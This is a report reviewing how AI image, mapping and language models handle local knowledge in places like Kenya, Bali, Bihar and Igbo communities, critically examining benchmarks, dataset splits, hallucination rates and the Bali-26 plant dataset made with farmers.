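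In a pilot for *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered questions about which materials were available when an object was made. It got 97.6 per cent right for western artefacts and 85.3 per cent for Indian ones. There were only 84 western artefacts, and GPT-4o made two mistakes on them. The western and Indian artefacts also came from different sources, and one set may have been easier.

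GPT-4o is now several generations old, and most of the scores by income are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but until someone scores them by income and region, a high overall average is weak evidence that they do, for the reason given at the start of this section.

### Tropical plants

Tests on household objects are a poor substitute for tests on plants, because any adult can identify the objects. The 2019 LifeCLEF plant challenge, part of an annual competition for identification software, compared the software with human specialists. *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2019* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2019) describes the challenge's set of 10,000 species, mainly from the Guiana Shield and the northern Amazon. Many of these species had only a few training pictures, some of which came from web searches and were unreliable.

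The best system's first guess was right for about a third of the test plants. On a smaller set that five experts in the region's flora also tried to identify, it was right for about a quarter. The best botanist got about two-thirds of that set right, and three of the five got less than 40 per cent. A year earlier, on plants mostly from Europe and North America, the best systems had exceeded 80 per cent. The tropical test was hard for everyone, but the software lost much more of its accuracy than the best botanists did.

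The botanists scored low with only photographs to work from. They couldn't smell a crushed leaf, feel the bark or check the sap from a cut, all of which help a person identify a plant in the forest. An ordinary photograph may not contain enough information to separate two similar species, and more photographs of the same kind won't fix that.

Since then the organisers have tried a cheaper source of examples, the large collections of expert-named, dried tropical specimens in herbaria. In the 2020 and 2021 challenges, teams had to train mostly on these specimens and then identify living plants. This proved difficult because a pressed brown leaf looks very different from a green one on a tree. In 2022 the challenge grew to 80,000 species worldwide, and the best entries did far better than the herbarium-trained ones. Coverage has improved, but a worldwide average can hide poor results in particular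 regions, and the later scores can't be compared directly with the Amazonian ones of 2019. None of these challenges tested knowledge of how plants are used.

### Crops in Kenya

Crop maps need examples labelled by people on the ground, because a satellite image shows a patch of green but doesn't identify the crop. *Western AI Models "Fail Spectacularly" in Farms and Forests Abroad* (Chandran, 2026), an article in Rest of World, describes how the scientist Catherine Nakalembe dealt with this problem in western Kenya. She had plenty of satellite images but could not use AI to analyse them, because the existing data did not identify local crops. She then had dozens of volunteers wear helmets fitted with GoPro cameras. In two weeks they collected over five million images, which were used to train software to identify maize, beans and cassava.

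*Street2Sat* (Paliyam, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn photographs taken from the road into crop labels in the right place on a map. The camera records its position with each picture. One model finds and names the crop in the picture, and the system estimates the plant's distance and direction. It then moves the label from the road to a point inside the field. An error of 20 metres here can put a maize label on a neighbour's cassava. The labelled point becomes a training example for a second model, which uses only the satellite image.

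Many of the five million images must show the same fields, because if 50 volunteers rode for seven hours a day, each camera took a picture about every three and a half seconds. For a satellite map, the number of images matters less than how many different fields they show and how well those fields represent the region. Helmet cameras miss fields that can't be seen from the road, and two weeks cover only one part of the growing season. Even so, the method is a cheap way to get local examples where there were almost none, and farmers could check the crop names.

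Nakalembe has also helped to test other people's maps. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 public maps with reference points in eight African countries. The comparison covered only whether land was cropland, which is much easier to map than the type of crop. The maps often disagreed with one another, and their accuracy varied widely from country to country. A ministry that chose a map by its worldwide accuracy score could easily pick one that is inaccurate in its own country.

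### Shade coffee and the EU's deforestation rule

The European Union's deforestation regulation, as adopted in 2023, makes mapping mistakes a commercial problem for farmers. It bars companies from selling coffee, cocoa and five other commodities in the EU if the goods come from land cleared of forest for farming after 31 December 2020. Importers must supply the location of the plots. To help with checks, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes a world map of forest cover in 2020 at 10-metre resolution. The map has no legal force, but it is an obvious starting point for cautious buyers.

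Under the regulation, crops grown beneath trees are agriculture, not forest. But coffee or cocoa under tall shade trees can look much like forest from above. If the map marks such a plot as forest in 2020 and the plot produces coffee today, someone seems to have cleared it since then, even if a family has grown coffee there for 30 years. The opposite mistake, marking forest as farmland, would let later clearing go unnoticed.

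A map with a good overall score can still produce mostly false alarms, because few farms have broken the rule. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 coffee farms replaced forest after 2020, and that the map correctly shows forest on those 20 but also wrongly shows it on 10 per cent of the other 980. It would then flag 118 farms, of which 98, or 83 per cent, have done nothing wrong. The 10 per cent is invented. An error rate for all the world's forests can't replace a regional one, which inspectors would have to find by visiting a random sample of the region's old shade plots and checking how many the map shows as forest.

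A farmer whose land is wrongly flagged has to find proof of what it looked like years ago, such as dated photographs, old sales receipts or a surveyor's report. Large estates can usually afford this, but for a smallholder with one hectare it may cost more than the extra income from an export buyer. The buyer also has little reason to wait, since the regulation allows for a maximum fine of at least 4 per cent of a company's annual EU turnover. Dropping a flagged farm is cheaper than investigating it, and the farmer may then have to sell to a local trader for less.

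Some alerts reflect real forest loss. Kalischek, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Cocoa plantations are associated with deforestation in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana*, trained a model on the locations of known cocoa farms and checked its map on the ground. They linked cocoa to more than 37 per cent of forest loss in Ivorian protected areas and found that official figures understated Ghana's cocoa area by up to 40 per cent. Their map shows that models can identify cocoa as a separate category when someone collects the training examples, although heavily shaded cocoa is harder to tell from forest than open plantations are.

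### Three causes of error

A low score in one region can come from too few local examples, missing categories, or sensors too coarse for small plots. The score alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, and each needs a different fix.

One way to test for a shortage of examples is to add local pictures and retrain. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with a model trained on ImageNet, replacing most of its 38,353 training images with the same number from GeoDE. Accuracy rose by 24 points on African pictures, from 62.7 to 86.7 per cent, and by 20.1 points on European ones. Since the African gain was only about four points larger, most of the improvement probably came from training on pictures taken in the same way as the test pictures. Some of the learning carried over to Dollar Street, which has a different style, where average accuracy for 13 kinds of object rose from 60 to 69 per cent.

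Ordinary tests don't reveal missing categories. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looked for them by relabelling Dollar Street. The researchers used AI models to describe what each picture showed, and corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. They then took the 100 rarest objects, such as the calabash and the earthen pot, and looked for them in the category lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories had eight of them, COCO's had two and GeoDE's had none. Open Images, with almost 20,000 categories, had 61. In all, 34 objects were on none of the lists. Dollar Street's own list had only five, although all 100 objects came from its pictures.

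Nwatu and colleagues then tried describing objects by function. They replaced "bed" with a phrase about something that provides a place to sleep, which fits a straw mat in Malawi as well as a mattress. CLIP's performance gap between rich and poor homes typically fell by 6 percentage points, and a newer model's fell by 11. But CLIP also found fewer of the right pictures overall, partly because it matched single words. For example, it returned pictures of dishes when the prompt described an object that cleans dishes. Combining the name with the function worked better for poor homes and slightly worse for rich ones. For a plant dataset, the equivalent would be adding "leaf for wrapping food" to the species name. However, the descriptions came from GPT-4o rather than the households, and a language model's description of a rare plant's uses may be wrong.

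When the sensor is too coarse, neither new examples nor new categories will help. A square plot of a quarter of a hectare is 50 metres on each side, so at most one of Landsat's 30-metre pixels can lie wholly inside it. Every other pixel that touches the plot mixes the farmer's crop with whatever grows beside it. Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels are small enough for 16 to 25 to fit inside the plot, but one of them may still cover a shade tree, the coffee beneath it and a banana plant. To test whether the sensor is the problem, researchers can train the same kind of model on sharper images of the same plots, with the same labels, and check whether accuracy rises sharply.

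These causes often occur together. A shade-coffee plot may be missing from the training examples, have no category and be only a few pixels wide, so fixing just one of these problems can appear not to work. Nakalembe's cameras provided both local examples and crop names, but they could not improve the satellite's resolution.

### Few systems get an outside check

Researchers with access to a model or its output ran all of these tests. Once a government or company starts using a system, outsiders may never test it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty in ten years. By comparison, researchers have listed 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and a British government study counted 524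 firms that supply AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

The few audits are also concentrated in a handful of countries, mainly in Latin America and India, and cover subjects such as hospital care, welfare and face recognition. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, regions that grow much of the world's coffee and cocoa. Their organisation, Eticas, came closest with thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, carried out with the German development agency GIZ. Some of these assessed farming systems.

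Eticas is paid to do audits, so it has an interest in showing that there are too few. The count also leaves out unpublished work, including two audits Eticas completed in Latin America. But unpublished audits don't help a farmer who wants to dispute a map. Auditors may also lack access to a system, as Amnesty International did when it tried to audit one that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records.

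Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main shortage is money rather than skill, and that development banks and foundations should require independent evaluation as a condition of their grants. This seems practical for crop and forest maps, many of which depend on such funders. A grant could require mapmakers to report accuracy for each region and each main type of farming, and to have local farmers help check the reference answers.

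## Tests of what language models know of local knowledge

When a farmer asks a chatbot a typed or spoken question without a picture, the answer depends mostly on what the chatbot's language model has learned from text. Researchers have tested such models on the customs of one people, a traditional medicine, farming in one Indian state and life in American counties. Few of the test questions concern wild plants or land, so the evidence about local ecological knowledge is partly indirect. Much of it also comes from models that newer ones replaced long ago.

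### Choosing an answer and explaining one

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents CAB-Igbo, a test of 296 questions drawn from community sources and each checked by native speakers. The questions cover family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The test has no section on farming or wild plants, but one question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces, which a botanist could fail to answer even after identifying the nut.

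Every question exists in English and Igbo, and in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of four answers. The wrong answers include Western customs, customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa. In the open format, the model has no options to choose from and must explain the answer in two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist scored eight models' open answers to 59 of the questions.

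On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 per cent of its choices right and 26.0 per cent of its explanations fully correct. No other model got more than 4.5 per cent of its explanations fully correct.

Multiple-choice questions overstate understanding because a model only has to recognize the right answer, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a custom doesn't supply answers to choose from. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get a quarter of the questions right by chance, or half if it can rule out two options. Some options are easy to rule out. In a question on an Igbo proverb about sharing with the extended family first and the nuclear family second, one wrong option calls for "strictly" equal portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism".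 A good test-taker would distrust that wording without knowing any Igbo proverbs. Shuffling the options also significantly lowered the accuracy of four models, including the two best known, so part of their score depended on the order.

The open format is also stricter, since a partly correct explanation doesn't count as fully correct. A second linguist might have been more lenient. The linguist gave each answer the same score for accuracy as for cultural richness. Uzor and colleagues reply that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why every accurate answer was also rich. The two scores should probably be treated as a single measure.

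For six of the eight models, the accuracy of the explanations did not change significantly when the question was in Igbo instead of English, although scores already close to zero can't fall much further, so this comparison is less informative than it looks. The main decline was in the quality of the language, and the two smallest models often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Better translation would not have fixed the main problem, because the models lacked the knowledge in English too. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo, perhaps because it had learned some of the answers from Igbo texts.

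Uzor and colleagues then had Gemini score the other models' answers. Its scores matched the linguist's closely on language quality but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where they were much higher. Many developers use one language model to score another because it is cheap. If the linguist was right, that method would miss most of the gap.

### Tibetan medicine

*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on Tibetan medicine, a subject closer to plant knowledge. Its 4,719 questions cover 467 diseases and are based on the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's founding text. Most are multiple choice, with one wrong option each from Tibetan medicine, Chinese medicine and biomedicine. Specialists in each tradition supplied the answers.

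Six models from late 2025 and early 2026 had average scores from 40.6 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 60.6 per cent (Qwen3.5) when given no worked example. On questions about which medicine to prescribe, the part closest to knowledge of medicinal plants, they scored from 31 to 66 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' main measure doesn't establish their conclusion that the models' mistakes drift systematically towards the two outside traditions. Two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picked wrong answers at random would choose an outside one twice as often as a Tibetan one. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, as such measures usually do, they correspond to ratios of roughly 1.6 to 2.5, some below the ratio of 2 expected by chance and some above it.

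A follow-up test is more convincing. The researchers took questions that each model had already answered correctly and offered three treatments, each correct in its own tradition. The prompt made clear that the question was about Tibetan medicine. Four of the models chose the Tibetan treatment in 72 to 85 per cent of cases, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in only 50 per cent. When the researchers replaced the Chinese treatment with one that was wrong even in Chinese medicine, DeepSeek chose the replacement 40.5 per cent of the time, more often than the correct Tibetan treatment.

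A patient might not notice such a substitution, because the models write Tibetan well. On open questions, most scored between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1 for language, but content scores were mostly between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and its scores matched the experts' only loosely, though the experts did not agree closely with one another either.

Tibetan medicine has a written canon, licensed physicians and a national standard for naming diseases. A model that does poorly on it will probably do worse on unwritten remedies known in only one village. But the canon isn't the whole tradition, and a physician from another region or lineage might dispute some of the answers.

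### Farm advice in Bihar and Kenya

Digital Green, a non-profit that runs a chatbot for farmers, tested models on real questions from the Indian state of Bihar. Agricultural experts corrected 11,966 answers and added details such as local planting dates and approved pesticides, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). The team then split each answer into an average of about nine single facts. A typical fact is how much urea to put on a hectare of rice 21 days after transplanting.

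Ten general models, all now old, included between 13.4 and 42.1 per cent of the experts' facts in their answers, with Gemini 1.5 Pro the best. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini (trained it further) on the experts' answers. This raised the share of the experts' facts it included from 26.2 to 50.3 per cent, but its precision, the share of its own facts that matched the experts', fell from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent. In a blind comparison, agronomists still preferred the tuned model's answer for 203 of 308 questions.

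Adding more data did not reliably help. The team mixed the experts' answers with material from documents, videos, the web and other language models. After tuning on 62,000 of these mixed examples, the model covered slightly fewer of the facts than it had with no tuning. After tuning on 130,000, it covered 43.8 per cent of them, still less than with the experts' answers alone, though its precision was higher.

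A short answer can leave out facts and still be accurate, useful advice. Llama 3 8B said very little, so it had the lowest coverage but a precision of 94.2 per cent. The tuned model also had an advantage because it had learned what this team of experts tends to include. The experts were extension officers, agronomists and farmer trainers, so the test measures locally adapted professional advice, which only partly overlaps with what farmers learn from their own fields.

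The difference may show in the tuned model's weakest result, an F1 score of 0.23 for when to harvest vegetables, compared with an average of 0.61 for irrigation. Singh and colleagues point out that the right time to harvest depends on the variety, the weather and the market. Farmers judge it every season, and it is hard to put into a fixed list of facts.

Other evidence is more favourable to general models. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five chatbot services in Kenya and Bihar. Agronomists compared several general models on 114 English questions and answers and rated them all very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. Both results can be right, since an agronomist may be satisfied with a sound answer that contains only a third of the facts on another expert's list. The agronomists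 also struggled to write difficult questions with one right answer, because the right answer depends so much on what grew on the plot before and which supplies the farmer can afford.

A survey of more than 800 users found them more willing to recommend these services than farmers usually are to recommend digital advice. Those who wouldn't recommend them complained most often about incomplete or irrelevant information. Thirty per cent of the users had some form of higher education, so they were not typical smallholders.

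Some failures occur before the model's knowledge is used. Most of these services turn speech into text and translate it into English before looking for an answer. Collis and colleagues report that the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" came out as "mosquitoes", and spellings of the word for paddy rice as "money". The services then searched for the wrong thing.

### Local facts in the United States

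Models fail on American places as well as on places like Bihar, so the north-south divide does not fully explain their failures. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About two-fifths of the questions come from censuses and other official records, and the rest come from local news and local Reddit forums. Topics include a county's cropland fertilisation rate and the year a programme began monitoring a glacier in Montana.

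The best score on non-statistical questions was 56.8 per cent. No model scored above 15.5 per cent on statistical questions, where an answer had to be within 2 per cent of the true figure. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The low scores on statistics are weak evidence about local knowledge in the usual sense, since hardly anyone who lives in a county could state its median income that precisely. The other questions are more relevant, and the models missed over 40 per cent of them, even though the questions were in English and about one of the most thoroughly documented countries in the world.

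Part of the gap therefore affects small places anywhere. *LOCALBENCH* can't show how large that part is, because nobody has asked the same models equivalent questions about Kenyan counties or Indian districts.

Letting a model search the web had mixed effects:

| Model | Other questions, without search | With search | Statistics, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
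| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

Gao and colleagues report a 13.6-point gain for Gemini with search, but that figure matches a comparison with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing a single Gemini model with and without search gives a gain of 4.3 points. GPT-4.1 did worse with search on questions from news and forums, so access to documents didn't ensure that it used them well.

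### How much the answers vary

A model can give correct answers and still repeat the same few facts to everyone. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured this repetition for 27 models and 155 topics, many of them famous people and events from 12 countries. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, based on real users' requests to ChatGPT. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 69.5 million individual claims.

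A program then grouped claims that mean the same thing. Two claims belong together if each follows from the other, so "Shannon founded information theory" and "Shannon did not found information theory" go into separate groups, although most of the words are the same. The diversity score comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is each group's share of all the claims. If a model makes four different claims about the sugar palm equally often, the diversity is 4. If one claim accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the others for 1 per cent each, the diversity is about 1.2, because the model almost always makes the same claim. Because rare claims take more sampling to find, Wright and colleagues also trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of the claims expected from its source.

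The diversity of output had risen since 2023 in three of the four model families, but nearly all the models still produced less diverse output than the first 20 results of a Google search. This supports Peterson's assumption that AI draws on a narrower range than the full source. Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones, and the output of large models was about a fifth less diverse than that of medium-sized ones. Giving the models search results to draw on (retrieval) raised diversity by about 70 per cent on average.

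Retrieval helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with those from several other countries, and the benefit closely followed how varied the search results were. The researchers had searched from the United States, so local searches might have produced a different pattern. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. In five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English article significantly more than the one in the local language, and in no country did they reflect the local-language article significantly more.

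This test doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented fact raises the score as much as a rare correct one. Mistakes may account for some of the small models' lead. The topics were also well known enough to have decent English Wikipedia pages, which most village farming practices lack.

### When a model guesses

A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if the model declines to answer questions about it. In late 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models do this. The current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 open questions and scores accuracy separately from the "hallucination rate". This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

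The rates for recent models differ greatly. The September figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the others from the company's later reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Date of figure | Guesses when it lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 51% |
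| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 per cent, much better than its predecessor's 92 per cent, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate rose part of the way back. A low rate does not prove that a model knows much. In a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67 per cent of the answers right.

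Suppose that a model guesses 59 per cent of the time when it lacks an answer, and that every guess is wrong. On a well-documented subject, it has the right answer to 67 questions out of 100 and guesses at 19 of the other 33, so 22 per cent of the 86 answers it gives are wrong. On local plants, it has the right answer to only 20 questions out of 100 and guesses at 47 of the other 80, so 70 per cent of its 67 answers are wrong, though they may read just as well as those on the first subject. If the model guessed only 4 per cent of the time, it would decline 77 of the 100 questions about plants. The user would soon realise that it is a poor source on them and could ask a neighbour instead.

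The figure of 20 is invented, and AA-Omniscience tests general knowledge, so the rates for questions about local plants could be higher or lower. *LOCALBENCH* gives a small real example from older models. GPT-4o answered 39.8 per cent of the questions about county statistics and GPT-4.1 answered all of them, yet both had an accuracy of 6.2 per cent, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's extra answers must have been wrong.

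Guessing also hides gaps in a chatbot's knowledge from developers, because a confident wrong answer looks correct until someone who knows the subject checks it. A log of questions the chatbot declined would show developers which crops and districts to collect information about.

### What scale and retrieval can reach

It is unclear whether the gap between well-documented and poorly documented places is shrinking, because nobody has given the same test of local knowledge to one generation of models after another. Models have made real progress, though. GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-4o on *LOCALBENCH*'s questions from news and forums, answers have become more varied since 2023, and agronomists in Kenya and India were happy with general models. The tests on Igbo culture, Tibetan medicine and farming do not include the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher because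 they have improved so much at other tasks.

Model size alone seems to matter less than arguments for larger models suggest. In *LOCALBENCH*, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) got 27.5 per cent of the questions from news and forums right, and the one with 235 billion got 27.3 per cent. In Bihar, a small model tuned on local answers covered more of the experts' facts than any of the larger untuned models. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) lists other models that developers in India have adapted to Indian farming and to Ayurveda, a traditional Indian medicine. Better data and training may explain as much of newer models' gains as size does.

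Retrieval works best when someone has written the answer down and a search can find it, but searches miss some local writing. Gao and colleagues note that search engines index county newsletters, small forums and municipal reports poorly, and that the answer is often scattered across several of them. Better indexing and searches in local languages could recover much of this writing.

The farm-advice services instead searched their own collections of vetted documents, which gave them more control. But Collis and colleagues found that most good, up-to-date farming material was in English, and that translation could not make up for missing information on some crops or a lack of advice suited to the region. Someone had to find each document, check it and get permission to use it, and separate teams often repeated one another's work.

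No search can find a plant use that exists only in speech. A larger model might infer a likely use from related plants or neighbouring peoples, but that would be a guess until someone asked the people who use the plant.

Other facts are too recent or too specific for any archive, such as what a farmer planted last season, how much fertiliser is already in the soil and what the nearest shop has in stock. The farmer knows these facts, and Collis and colleagues want models to become better at noticing what is missing and asking the user for it.

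## A plant dataset made with farmers in Bali

In 2020, Böhlen and Sujarwo tried to turn farmers' knowledge of plants into data that a model could learn from. They worked with farmers in three villages in central Bali, who filmed plants with their phones and named them aloud. The project produced Bali-26, a collection of more than 50,000 labelled images, and Catch and Release, open-source software that turns such videos into training data.

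The idea came partly from the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who documented the Balinese village of Bayung Gede in the 1930s with film, written notes and hundreds of photographs. They thought these records together captured things that no single one could. Böhlen and Sujarwo hoped that machine learning could likewise represent how people live with plants, not just which species they have.

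### From phone video to labelled image

The researchers drew up a list of important plants with an expert in Balinese ethnobotany, then discussed with the growers where to film each one. Gusti Sutarjana's family, for example, had cacao, taro, patchouli and sugar palm on its forest plot. The growers sent their videos by phone to a server in Switzerland, a country the researchers chose for its strong digital rights.

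If a grower says "durian" while filming one with a phone, the software can turn the speech into text and attach the word to images from that moment. Nobody has to crop the images or outline the plant. The software removes blurred images, and the researchers deleted irrelevant ones from the beginnings and ends of some videos. They could also set labels by hand, and they don't report how many labels came from speech, so it is hard to judge how much work the method saved.

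Experts who had not been in the field could watch the videos and correct the labels. This helped when the team discovered that it had filmed several species of bamboo by mistake. It asked the growers to film the right one, bamboo petung, and they sent new videos. Most image collections stop changing once they are published, but this team could go back to the same people whenever it found a gap. The people who named the plants had also seen them growing, unlike the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled ImageNet.

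After checking a video, the researchers paid the grower through a locally popular social media app. Böhlen and Sujarwo set the payments in US dollars, each worth about 16,000 rupiah at the time, so that growers would benefit when the Indonesian currency fell. A hypothetical $10 payment would be worth 160,000 rupiah at that rate, 170,000 if the rupiah weakened to 17,000 to the dollar, and 150,000 if it strengthened to 15,000. The researchers say that everyone on the team profited in some way. They don't give the amounts, the hours of work or whether a video of the wrong plant earned anything, so readers can't tell from their account whether the pay was fair.

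### What the collection contains

The printed list of the 26 plants has only 25 names. The missing name is probably banana, which *From images in the wild to video-informed image classification* (Böhlen, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows as one of the categories. The list also pairs the name "Coffea Arabica" with *Coffea canephora*, the scientific name for robusta, so it is unclear which coffee the growers filmed. Anyone who reuses the data has to sort out these small mistakes.

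Bali has about 1,600 species of seed plants, and Böhlen and Sujarwo present their dataset of 26 plants as a proof of concept. Each plant has between 1,200 and 2,500 images. A single label covers its leaves, flowers, fruit and bark at different ages, and sometimes the harvested plant at a market. Dragon fruit, for example, appears as young and mature leaves, as a flower, and as fruit at several stages of ripening. Its background also varies because it climbs on other plants. This variety helps a model recognise dragon fruit in new surroundings, but with only one label for the plant, the model can't learn to tell whether the fruit is ripe.

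The number of images makes the collection look more varied than it is. The images came from "hundreds" of videos. If that means 200 to 999, each video supplied 50 to 250 images on average, and each plant appeared in roughly 8 to 38 videos. Many of the images must therefore show the same plant from almost the same angle.

### The scores in 2020

Böhlen and Sujarwo trained five image classifiers on half of the images and tested them on the other half. The table also shows each classifier's accuracy on the training images.

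| Network | Top-1 error on Bali-26 | Top-1 error on ImageNet | Accuracy on Bali-26 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanillaNet, a simple baseline | 57% | not given | 92% |
| AlexNet | 47% | 43% | 97% |
| SqueezeNet | 62% | 42% | 98% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28% | 22% | 99% |
| ResNet-152 | 21% | 22% | 99% |

The best network did about as well on Bali-26 as on ImageNet, but it had an easier task, with 26 names to choose from instead of 1,000. It was rarely wrong about patchouli or zodia, an aromatic shrub, but was wrong much more often about mango and water guava.

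The researchers also tested the best network on pictures of plants in use, which made up only about 10 per cent of the images of those plants. In tests of only 70 to 85 images each, it misidentified 38 per cent of pictures of snake fruit at a market, 8 per cent of bamboo at a building site and 2 per cent of dragon fruit at a market. The right name for the snake fruit was nearly always among the network's top three answers, so the errors probably involved just one or two other plants. Böhlen and Sujarwo describe the network as robust across these contexts, which seems generous for snake fruit. The errors rose markedly when the researchers left pictures of plants in use out of the training data.

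These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plant-identification service Pl@ntNet covers 85,000 species. In March 2026, its top prediction was correct for 88.6 per cent of single images in its own test, compared with 79 per cent for the best network on Bali-26. Its accuracy was only 72.1 per cent on a set of smaller images from iNaturalist, and neither figure measures its accuracy in a Balinese forest garden. Still, researchers on a similar project today could probably start with an existing service to name common plants and spend their time recording what people know about them.

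### Did the test use familiar videos?

The scores could be too high if images from the same video ended up in both halves. A random split would almost always cause this overlap, because a typical video yielded 50 or more images.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the test images have a near-copy in the training half, and that the network gets 95 per cent of those right but only 55 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 55 = 79 per cent, the same as the best network's. These percentages are invented to show how a network with an overall error rate of 21 per cent could have an error rate of 45 per cent on plants it had never seen.

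Böhlen and Sujarwo say they shuffled the images before training, and don't mention keeping images from the same video together. They also say they were looking for better ways to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training images and does poorly on others. This makes a random split fairly likely.

However, the gap between 99 per cent accuracy on the training images and 79 per cent on the test images suggests that most test images were not near-copies. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes accuracy of almost 100 per cent on both halves as a typical sign that video frames were split at random. The high error for mango is also a little surprising if the split was random, because a plant that appears in only a few similar videos should then be easy to recognise. The researchers may have split the videos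 properly, or taken images far enough apart to differ. Anyone who can trace the published images back to their videos could settle the question by splitting them by video and retraining the model.

Tests on other kinds of data show how much the split can matter. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian wildlife cameras in which a model's accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent at the locations used in training to 68.7 per cent at new ones. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026), a model that identified trees from laser scans was 93.6 per cent accurate with a random split and 81.5 per cent accurate when tested on whole forests left out of its training data. Part of that drop came from having fewer training examples of some species, but accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points among species with plenty of examples left.

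Keeping all the frames from a video in the same split takes no extra work. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), for instance, used five video sequences of apples for training, a sixth for adjusting the system and three for the final test. An even better test for Bali-26 would use a garden that did not appear in the training videos, since two videos of the same tree can look much alike.

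### Cinnamon, lychee and the missing seasons

The team had too few examples of cinnamon after its first field trip, so it asked for more. One of the growers found cinnamon plants at several stages of growth and sent ten 12-second videos. After the team retrained ResNeXt-50 with images from these videos, its error on cinnamon fell from 26 to 5 per cent.

This is the best evidence for the project's main practical claim, that local people can quickly fix a gap in the data. But Böhlen and Sujarwo do not say whether they tested the new model only on the old cinnamon images or also on images from the new videos. If they included new images, part of the improvement may have come from those images being easier, or from the model having trained on others from the same videos. A test on cinnamon trees from another village would have been more convincing.

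So little film could plausibly help. Fergus adapted a model of European animals to British wildlife, and it was about as accurate with 150 or so training images per category as with ten times as many. The original model could already recognize many of the animals, so the result may not carry over to Balinese plants. But it suggests that the team could have done well with fewer images of more trees.

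The new cinnamon images also made the results for lychee worse, but the researchers don't report by how much or explain why. A model trained on more cinnamon images may more often label unclear pictures of lychee as cinnamon. In an average over all 26 plants, the 21-point gain for cinnamon adds 0.8 points, while a 10-point loss for lychee would subtract about 0.4, so the two changes together would still raise the average.

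Lychee was already difficult because the main filming had missed its season, which is mostly in December. The filming also missed the mango season, and Böhlen and Sujarwo attribute the poor results for both plants to these gaps. The test images had the same gaps, so the scores don't measure how well a model would recognise a mango tree full of ripe fruit. A person would identify that tree more easily than one without fruit, but a model trained on few images of the fruit might do worse on it.

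The first collection also had nothing from the dry season, when different plants flower. The growers, who were there all year, could have filled both gaps better than visiting researchers. That would have required paying them for at least a year of filming and testing the model separately for each season.

### Several plants in one picture

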